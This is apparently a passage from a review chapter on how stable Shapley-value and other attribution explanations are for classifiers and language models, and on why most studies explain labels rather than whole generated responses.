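These results are for small classifiers from several years ago, although *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) reprints them as a dissertation chapter. Estimating many scores from few coalitions is hard whether the value function is the probability of a label or of a written response. But the number of coalitions needed depends on the model and the value function, so the numbers in the table may not apply to vision-language and text generation models.

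#### Vision-language models

Parcalabescu and Frank repeated part of their decoder study three times, using VQA and the VALSE items about whether something is present in a picture. They show the standard deviations of the text shares and of CC-SHAP only in charts, and they don't explain what changed between the runs.

Even a very small standard deviation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because repetition can't reveal an error that is the same every time. In the earlier example of 36 irrelevant patches, noise lowered the text share from 100% to about 58%. If someone averaged the share over 100 such answers, repeating the whole experiment would typically change the average by only about 0.3 points, but the average would be about 42 points too low each time.

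The three runs also don't show whether individual image regions keep their scores. Indirect evidence suggests they may not. In Pollard and Wray's experiments, nearly identical video frames often got very different scores. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found that KernelSHAP gave noticeably different scores to players with almost the same effect, even with 1,500 coalitions. A direct test would be to explain the same answer about the same photograph several times, with new coalitions each time, and compare the top regions.

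#### Filling gaps with random values

Some removal rules are random too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied them on tabular data about loans, incomes and diabetes, not text. The software removes a feature by replacing its value with values from 100 rows of the training data and averaging the model's outputs.

The researchers used two random seeds, one for training the model and one mainly for choosing the rows. They varied one seed at a time, produced five explanations of each prediction and compared all ten pairs. They judged whether a disagreement was large by comparing it with null models, which generate random explanations. The null model for the sizes of the scores divides a total of 0.4 among the features at random, and the one for the rankings starts from a shared order and makes random swaps.

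The least stable results came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features each. With the model fixed, the distance between two explanations almost never exceeded the level set by the null model. But the set of top three features changed in 49% of comparisons, and the top feature changed in 43%. The top feature changed in only 4% of comparisons on the German Credit dataset and 6% on the Diabetes dataset.

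The contrast between small distances and changed rankings is partly due to the thresholds. The paper's formula sets the threshold for ten features at a distance of about 0.125. Only 6.7% of the borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, so a person with a predicted risk of 2% would have scores that add up to roughly −0.05. Two such explanations could hardly be 0.125 apart. But the threshold for the top three features is so low that any change exceeds it. The raw figures are more informative. The top feature changes in 43% of comparisons, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell a borrower the main reason for a decision.

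The median applicant in the dataset had three features that appeared in the top three in at least four of the five explanations. The explanations were unusually inconsistent for one loan applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No feature was in the top three in more than three of that applicant's five explanations, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

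Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so the software could run all 1,024 coalitions, and the changes came from the choice of rows alone. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100 reduced changes in the top three from 49% to 19%. German Credit has 16 features, too many for the software to run every coalition within its budget. Even when the software used every training row, the top three changed in about 9–13% of comparisons for two neural networks, so coalition sampling is the likely cause.

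In text, too, deleting a word or replacing it with a fixed mask token adds no randomness, but filling the gap with sampled words, as ReAGent does, adds some. Running more coalitions with the same few replacements wouldn't remove the noise from sampling those replacements.

#### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to get the same scores every time, but it doesn't reduce the noise, because the scores still depend on an arbitrary choice of coalitions.

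When Hwang and colleagues replaced the 100 random rows with representatives of 100 clusters in the training data, repeated explanations became much more alike. They then compared both kinds of explanation with ones that used all the training rows. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with clusters, but in only 6% with random rows. Using clusters changes the rule for removing features, so the scores are more stable but measure something different.

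Learned estimators such as Seq2SHAP also return the same scores every time, but those scores depend on the random seed used in training. Yang and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict Shapley values. When they repeated the training on the same data with different seeds, the rankings from different runs had correlations with each other of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. The correlations with the scores from 25 random orders, the best available reference, were only 0.61 and 0.42.

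Comparing the scores from a small sample with those from a much larger one, on a few dozen inputs, is a better check than repeating the same calculation. If the top words change, the small sample isn't enough. When a larger sample would take too much computation, merging words into phrases or patches into objects reduces the number of scores to estimate, but makes them less detailed.

### Sampling responses

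If the software generates a new response for each coalition, the scores can change even when it runs every coalition. *Shapley in Context* (2026) is one of the few studies to repeat the measurements, and it calculated the Shapley values 30 times. ChatGPT-5.2 read the 20-page section on risks in Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 annual report and rated the bank's overall risk from 0 to 10. The players were the section's six headings, so there were only 64 coalitions.

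| Heading | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 |

The intervals are for the average of 30 runs. Individual runs vary about √30 ≈ 5.5 times as much, so the operational score from one run would typically be within about 0.4 of the average, rather than 0.08. Credit would still nearly always rank first, and market and liquidity second. But in any one run, operational and legal risks are almost equally likely to rank in either order, and strategic risks score only slightly lower.

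The average rating for the full text was 10.0, the top of the scale, so nearly every run must have given it the maximum. The headings' attribution scores varied between runs even though the model's rating barely changed, so checking only whether the model repeats its rating would not reveal that variation.

Averaging over runs reduces this noise. Storing one response per coalition restores the completeness that new responses can break, but the scores can still differ in the next run. Always choosing the most likely token, as Naudot and colleagues did in part of their experiment on symptoms, removes most of the randomness. But if people's software samples the model's responses, the scores then explain a model that behaves differently from the one they use. Naudot and colleagues point out that repeated runs require especially heavy computation with reasoning models, because every run includes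 the model's internal reasoning.

If a second model grades the responses, its judgments can also vary. *MaxShapley* reduces this problem by rating only the displayed answer. When token probabilities are available, using them to score a fixed response avoids the randomness of generating new ones.

A risk rating is a single number, and the answers in Naudot and colleagues' experiment only had to name a disease, so neither experiment shows how stable the scores are when the model writes several paragraphs. The scores could be less stable, since one different word near the beginning can change everything after it. But a similarity score for a whole page might change little when one sentence changes. To find out, researchers would have to generate several long responses for each coalition and report the spread of the scores as well as their average.

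### Small changes to the input

Leave-one-out does not sample coalitions, so with a deterministic model its scores change only when the input or the model changes. Even a large change can be correct. For example, when either of two sentences is enough for an answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. If an editor then deletes the second sentence, the first becomes essential and its score rises sharply.

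Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured such changes on three text classification datasets. They added typos to the texts, or deleted, reordered or replaced words, or paraphrased the texts by translating them into German and back. They compared leave-one-out scores before and after each change, in 64,800 cases. The top-five overlap is the number of words in both top-five lists divided by the number in either.

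| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed, same label | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.89 |

The decoders' explanations were much more stable than those of the two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, even when the label stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model size may be the reason, since the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder.

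The way the study chooses the top word could also favour the decoders. If several words tie for the highest score, the study picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. A large model may give an easy label a probability so close to 1 that removing any single word leaves it at 1.00. All the words then tie, and the rule can pick the same early word before and after the change, which makes the explanation look stable even though the scores don't distinguish between the words. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

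The encoders' results also look odd. To the precision reported, RoBERTa kept its label in every case, even when up to a fifth of the characters or words changed. A classifier that gave every text the same label would produce the same result, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on the datasets. The comparison between encoders and decoders is therefore less secure than its narrow confidence intervals suggest.

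Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders. Replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the text changed it in only 2–3% of cases for both types of model. But the paper's formula compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an earlier word could count as a change even if the top word stayed the same. Comparing the words themselves would avoid this.

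Zhang and colleagues also tried LIME on 180 edited texts with BERT. The top word changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for leave-one-out on the same texts. LIME samples at random, so the top word might sometimes have changed without any edit. Explaining the unedited text several times would show how often this happens. LIME needs more runs if edits change the explanation no more than repetition does. If edits change it much more, the model is responding differently to the edited text, and extra runs won't help.

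What to do about real sensitivity depends on why someone wants the explanation. An auditor who needs to know why the model rejected one application should explain the exact text the model read, including typos. Someone who wants to describe how the model handles such applications in general should explain several versions of each text and report only the words that consistently score highly. Developers who find that a harmless typo changes the highest-scoring word may want to change the model rather than the explanation.

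### Retraining the model

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a text classifier for each task to isolate the effect of retraining. The copies used the same data and settings but different random seeds. They selected models with similar accuracy, chose texts that these models all labeled the same way, and explained those labels with layer-wise relevance propagation. That method has no randomness of its own, so any differences in the explanations came from the models. The results don't show how stable Shapley values would be.

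Their stability measure is the correlation between one model's scores and the average scores of the others. This gives higher values than correlating models in pairs, because averaging removes much of the noise from one of the two sets of scores. With many models, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7² = 0.49 between two individual models.

In the simplest task, sentences in one class contained the name "John" and those in the other contained "James". The explanations were almost identical across models, with nearly all the credit going to the name. They were slightly less stable when the researchers shuffled the words in every sentence before training.

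They then replaced "James" with random words, so a sentence belonged to the second class because "John" was missing, and no word in it could explain the label. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but stability for the second class fell to about 0.7. The remaining agreement seems to come partly from position, since words near the beginning or end of the sentence, or near the replaced word, tended to score higher. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show that the highlighted words caused the label.

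Stability also differed between two realistic tasks: it was higher for distinguishing astrophysics from mathematics abstracts than for distinguishing news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts contain more words that indicate their class. The articles were also more than twice as long as the abstracts and in a different language, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

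Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than the choice of rows did on their two smaller tabular datasets, and less on the two larger ones. A small dataset probably allows more equally good models that use different features. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be faithful to every retrained model.

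Evaluating more coalitions can't remove these differences, so a company that retrains its model should recompute old explanations before using them to describe the new version. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over many retrained models. This suits claims about what a training method usually produces, but the average may not describe the model that made a particular decision.

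## Why most studies have explained a label and not a written response

Many of the stability studies explained a classifier's label. Many studies of models that can write whole paragraphs also explain only an option letter or the word "yes". Researchers give several reasons for this, some more convincing than others.

### How the problem looked in 2024 and 2025

In *Usable XAI*, a review of ways to explain large language models, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that many attribution methods were designed for classification and don't transfer directly to generated text. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a generator can express the same judgement in many ways. Asked about a film review, it might write "it is a positive review" or say that the audience thinks the film is great. If removing a word makes the model switch from one wording to the other, the probability of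 the original sentence falls even though the judgement hasn't changed.

Wu and colleagues thought that removal and gradient methods would be fairly easy to extend to generated text. They were more doubtful about local surrogates, because few simple models can imitate a text generator. That objection is much weaker after ContextCite, from the same year, which fits a linear function to the probability of one fixed response, so the simple model does not have to generate text.

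Amara and colleagues also found in 2024 that most explanation methods for text were designed for classification. Their position paper lists 17 challenges in explaining generated text: six in building datasets, four in designing explanations and seven in evaluating them. One challenge is the shortage of correct explanations to compare a method's explanations with. For classification, the ERASER benchmark collects passages that people marked as the reasons for a label, but there was no comprehensive benchmark for text generation.

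One paper on explaining text generation proposes testing explanations with pairs of sentences that differ in a decisive word, such as "My sister went to the park and saw a" and the same sentence with "basement" in place of "park". A good explanation of the next word should give the changed word a high score. But this tests the explanation of only one word of output, not a full response.

Sarpong and Commey recommend attribution methods for six kinds of model or application, including images, tables and text classification. They recommend none for large language models, where they call attribution largely an open problem. They blame the amount of computation required, random sampling and uncertainty about which unit of text to explain. Their survey is dated July 2026, but they searched the literature between January and April 2025 and planned to cover work only up to the end of 2024, with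 one exception, so it covers little of the past two years' work on methods.

These reviews are good evidence that work on labels came first and dominated the field until about 2024, but they don't show by how much. For example, Sarpong and Commey sort the 105 works they cite by role, such as introducing or testing a method, and not by the kind of output explained.

### Is there a theory of Shapley values for open-ended text?

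In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) write that they know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for language models, especially for open-ended text. They make this remark in an appendix on related work, not in a systematic review. The preprint appeared in December 2025, but the paper is in the AISTATS 2025 proceedings, so they may have written the remark earlier.

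They add that Shapley methods need standardised inputs and outputs, correct answers, or both, which is too strong. The Shapley value needs one number for each coalition, and the log-probability of the model's own response is such a number whether or not the response is correct. Shapley's uniqueness theorem then applies as it does to a class score.

Other work partly addresses the gap for models that write new responses. In 2025, Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms still hold when a model samples its responses at random. *Shapley in Context*, from July 2026, proves that Shapley values for text satisfy a set of axioms, some inspired by finance, but the model output it considers is a measure of risk, which is already a number.

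No theorem determines which number should be used to score a written response. The log-probability of the original response and its similarity to a new response define two different games. Each game has unique Shapley values, but the Shapley axioms don't determine which game to use. If Rauba and colleagues' claim is about this choice, it still holds at the end of 2026.

#### Comparing many responses at once

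Their own method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), doesn't use Shapley values. It replaces one word of the prompt with a close synonym, samples many responses to both versions and converts every response into an embedding. It then computes the energy distance between the two sets of responses:

E = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first set) − (average distance within the second set)

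If the synonym makes no difference, responses from different sets are about as far apart as responses from the same set, and E is close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software shuffles the responses between the sets and recomputes E, hundreds of times.

Comparing sets of responses handles random sampling much better than comparing two single responses, but it takes a lot of computation. The published code samples 40 responses to each prompt, so testing three synonyms for each word in a prompt of 100 different words takes about 12,000 responses.

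In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this to confirm that the model is stable, but the test may have been too weak to detect the effects. In another experiment, the word rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14. Rauba and colleagues attribute such differences to the models, but noisy scores would also lower the correlation.

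### From class scores to whole responses

The next table groups twelve studies by what they explained. The studies illustrate the range but are not a representative sample, so the size of each group doesn't show how common that kind of study is.

| Output explained | Study | Number read from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Score of the predicted class |
| Class score | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Probability of the predicted label |
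| One answer token | Pollard and Wray, 2025 | Logit of the correct option letter |
| One answer token | Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, 2026 | Probabilities of "yes" and "no", or "true" and "false" |
| Fixed response | Miglani and colleagues, 2023 | Log-probability of the response |
| Fixed response | Cohen-Wang and colleagues (ContextCite), 2024 | Logit of the response's probability |
| Fixed response | Shilpika and colleagues, 2026 | Log-probability of the response |
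| Fixed response | Yuan and colleagues (VTRACE), 2026 | Internal contributions to the response, adjusted by its log-probability |
| Fixed or regenerated response | Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2025 | Log-probability, or similarity to a new response |
| Regenerated response | Goldshmidt (PixelSHAP), 2025 | Similarity between two responses |
| Regenerated response | Rauba and colleagues, 2025 | Distance between two sets of responses |
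| Regenerated response | *Shapley in Context*, 2026 | A risk rating from 0 to 10 |

The two studies in the second group use models that can generate text, but examine only one position in the output. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also rescale the probabilities so that only the permitted answers count. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and other words the remaining 0.6, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the model is explained as if it were a classifier with two labels.

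Studies that explain labels and studies that explain written responses overlap when the responses are short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that fixed-response scoring of a single token is the same as explaining the log-probability of a class. A risk rating is also close to a label, even if the model generates it each time.

Even Miglani and colleagues, who introduced Captum's tools for generated text, explain a label in one of their two demonstrations. A model had to judge whether a film review was positive, and they used Shapley values to measure how four example reviews in the prompt affected its one-word answer. Surprisingly, all four made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely. The most negative score, −0.28, went to an example that praised a film as "an amazing story" and was labelled positive.

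### The reasons researchers give

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give two reasons for limiting their study of language priors to one-token answers. First, yes-or-no and multiple-choice benchmarks come with correct answers and are the standard way to compare bias with accuracy. Second, longer responses would require studying different ways of generating text and of combining scores from responses of different lengths. They see this as further work rather than an obstacle, and they describe how it could be done.

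They propose keeping the model's response fixed and defining a separate game at each position. The value function again measures how far a coalition moves the next-token probabilities toward those from the text alone, this time over the whole vocabulary. The software computes the Language Prior Bias metric at every position and averages the results. They also suggest plotting the metric by position. A rising curve would indicate that the model relied on the image at first and then increasingly on its language prior.

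However, the curve could rise for another reason. Once the model has written "The banana is green, so it is", it can predict "unripe" from the prefix alone. All the coalitions and the text-only comparison then give similar probabilities, so the metric moves toward zero. If the metric was negative at the word "green", the curve rises even though the answer still depends on the picture. Averaging would also pull the scores of long responses toward zero. Combining the positions therefore looks harder than the proposal suggests, which makes the second reason more convincing.

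#### Nothing to check the answer against

Studies that do explain written responses also lack a correct explanation to compare theirs with. Rauba and colleagues say they rely on illustrative examples and ablations because their task isn't suited to benchmark comparisons. Wu and colleagues dealt with the problem by turning their explanations back into labels.

In one case study, they found the sentences of a paragraph that most influenced the written answers of Vicuna-7B, an open language model. They gave these sentences and the answer to a small classifier to predict whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.715 with these sentences, 0.634 with the whole paragraph, and 0.731 with sentences chosen by people. The selected sentences clearly helped the classifier judge the answers, but this doesn't show that Vicuna relied on them, since a good search tool might have picked the same ones.

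The other case study used attribution scores to detect ChatGPT responses that contained false or unverifiable information. The detector was right about 70% of the time. The figures for random guessing imply that about 88% of the test responses contained such information, so flagging every response would have been right more often.

Researchers can study written responses without correct explanations, because deletion tests don't need them and human annotations would measure only plausibility. The shortage of correct answers gives researchers a reason to prefer benchmarks with labels, but it hardly makes those benchmarks necessary.

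### Which obstacles hold up

Computing cost is one of the most common explanations. Rezaee and colleagues describe removal methods as prohibitively expensive for generated text, and Wu and colleagues compare the costs for a prompt of N words and a response of M words:

| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | N | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | 1 | M |
| Integrated Gradients | number of steps | number of steps × M |
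| LIME | number of samples | 0 |
| SHAP | 2ᴺ | 0 |

If the response stays fixed, its length M affects only the number of backward passes in the two gradient methods. Exact SHAP values are infeasible to compute for a long prompt even if the output is one word. The computation required is therefore a good reason to avoid Shapley values with many players, whether the output is a label or a longer response, but this makes it a weak reason to explain only labels. It is a stronger reason when the model has to write a new response for every coalition.

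Random sampling is also mainly a problem when responses are regenerated. Shilpika and colleagues explained some responses in which the model always chose the most likely token and others that it wrote with top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. Once the model has sampled a response, the software can score it like any other fixed text.

The lack of an agreed target for explanation is harder to dismiss. Nguyen lists one standard setting for classifiers and six for language models. Three of the six are for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of generating it from left to right. For the answer "Paris", researchers could ask which words of the prompt led to it, what explains a half-finished version of the text, or at which step the answer became Paris rather than another capital.

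Even researchers who explain the same finished response may combine its tokens differently. Captum adds up their log-probabilities, while Wu and colleagues rescale the scores for each output token before combining them, because function words such as "the" often produce much larger scores than nouns and verbs. The two procedures can rank the same prompt words differently, which makes explanations of a paragraph hard to compare with earlier work. Explaining an option letter avoids this choice because there is only one token.

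### Software and access to the model

Existing software may also have encouraged the focus on labels. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues looked for earlier removal methods for generated text, the most relevant work they found was a set of examples in the SHAP library's documentation. The library's PartitionSHAP method scores each output token separately, so they had to add up the scores to explain a whole response. They found no paper describing the method, and it took them considerable effort to work out how it handled models that return only text. An earlier survey had called another method, HEDGE, arguably the most suitable for text, but HEDGE works only for classifiers because it measures how far one class's score exceeds the others.

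According to Miglani and colleagues, Ecco and Inseq, two libraries for language models, concentrate on gradients and token-level scores. In 2023, Captum 0.7 added methods that remove parts of the input and the option to explain a whole response. Nguyen groups Captum with Inseq as tools that typically explain the next token, but this overlooks that option.

None of these researchers says that the software led them to explain a label. The idea that it did is a weak inference from the timing, because language models also became much better at writing during the same years.

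Researchers also have limited access to commercial models. Rezaee and colleagues noted in 2026 that proprietary interfaces hide both gradients and attention weights. Wu and colleagues had this problem with ChatGPT, so they computed their scores on Vicuna instead. Their explanations therefore describe how Vicuna processes ChatGPT's text, which may differ from how ChatGPT produced it.

Fixed-response scoring needs the probability of each token in a text that the user supplies. Some providers don't return token probabilities, and an interface that returns them only for newly generated tokens isn't enough, because the model may write something else once part of the input is missing. If the interface lets users supply the beginning of a response, they can request one token at a time. Scoring a 50-token response for 1,000 coalitions then takes 50,000 requests, and the short list of probabilities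 that the interface returns may still omit some of the original tokens.

Explaining an option letter takes only 1,000 requests, and the few permitted letters will usually be on the list. This is a strong practical reason to explain a letter when working with a commercial model. It can't account for the choice by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who used models whose internals they could read.

The best-supported causes are therefore the ones that researchers cite for their own studies, which are benchmarks with correct answers and the difficulty of combining scores over a long response. Software and restricted access plausibly contributed too, but the evidence for this is indirect.

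### How far this still holds at the end of 2026

Attribution methods can now explain written responses as well as labels. ContextCite and MExGen explain whole responses to long texts, and CAGE traces credit through several sentences of reasoning. For vision-language models, EAGLE explains captions, and VTRACE explains answers and the reasoning that leads to them.

Shapley-based studies of vision-language models tend to use coarser input units when they explain longer outputs. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues score individual words and small groups of patches, but only for one-token answers. Cafagna and colleagues explain whole captions, but with about ten image regions as players, and PixelSHAP explains whole responses in terms of a few objects. Parcalabescu and Frank come closest to combining detailed inputs with long outputs. They score patches and words for explanations the model writes, but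 they use few coalitions and average over the whole explanation.

The focus on labels is strongest in tests of reliability, where the main experiments on coalition sampling, small edits and retraining all used classifiers. Repeating the coalition-sampling experiment on a few hundred fixed captions would require an open model and a lot of computing time, but no annotated explanations or new theory.
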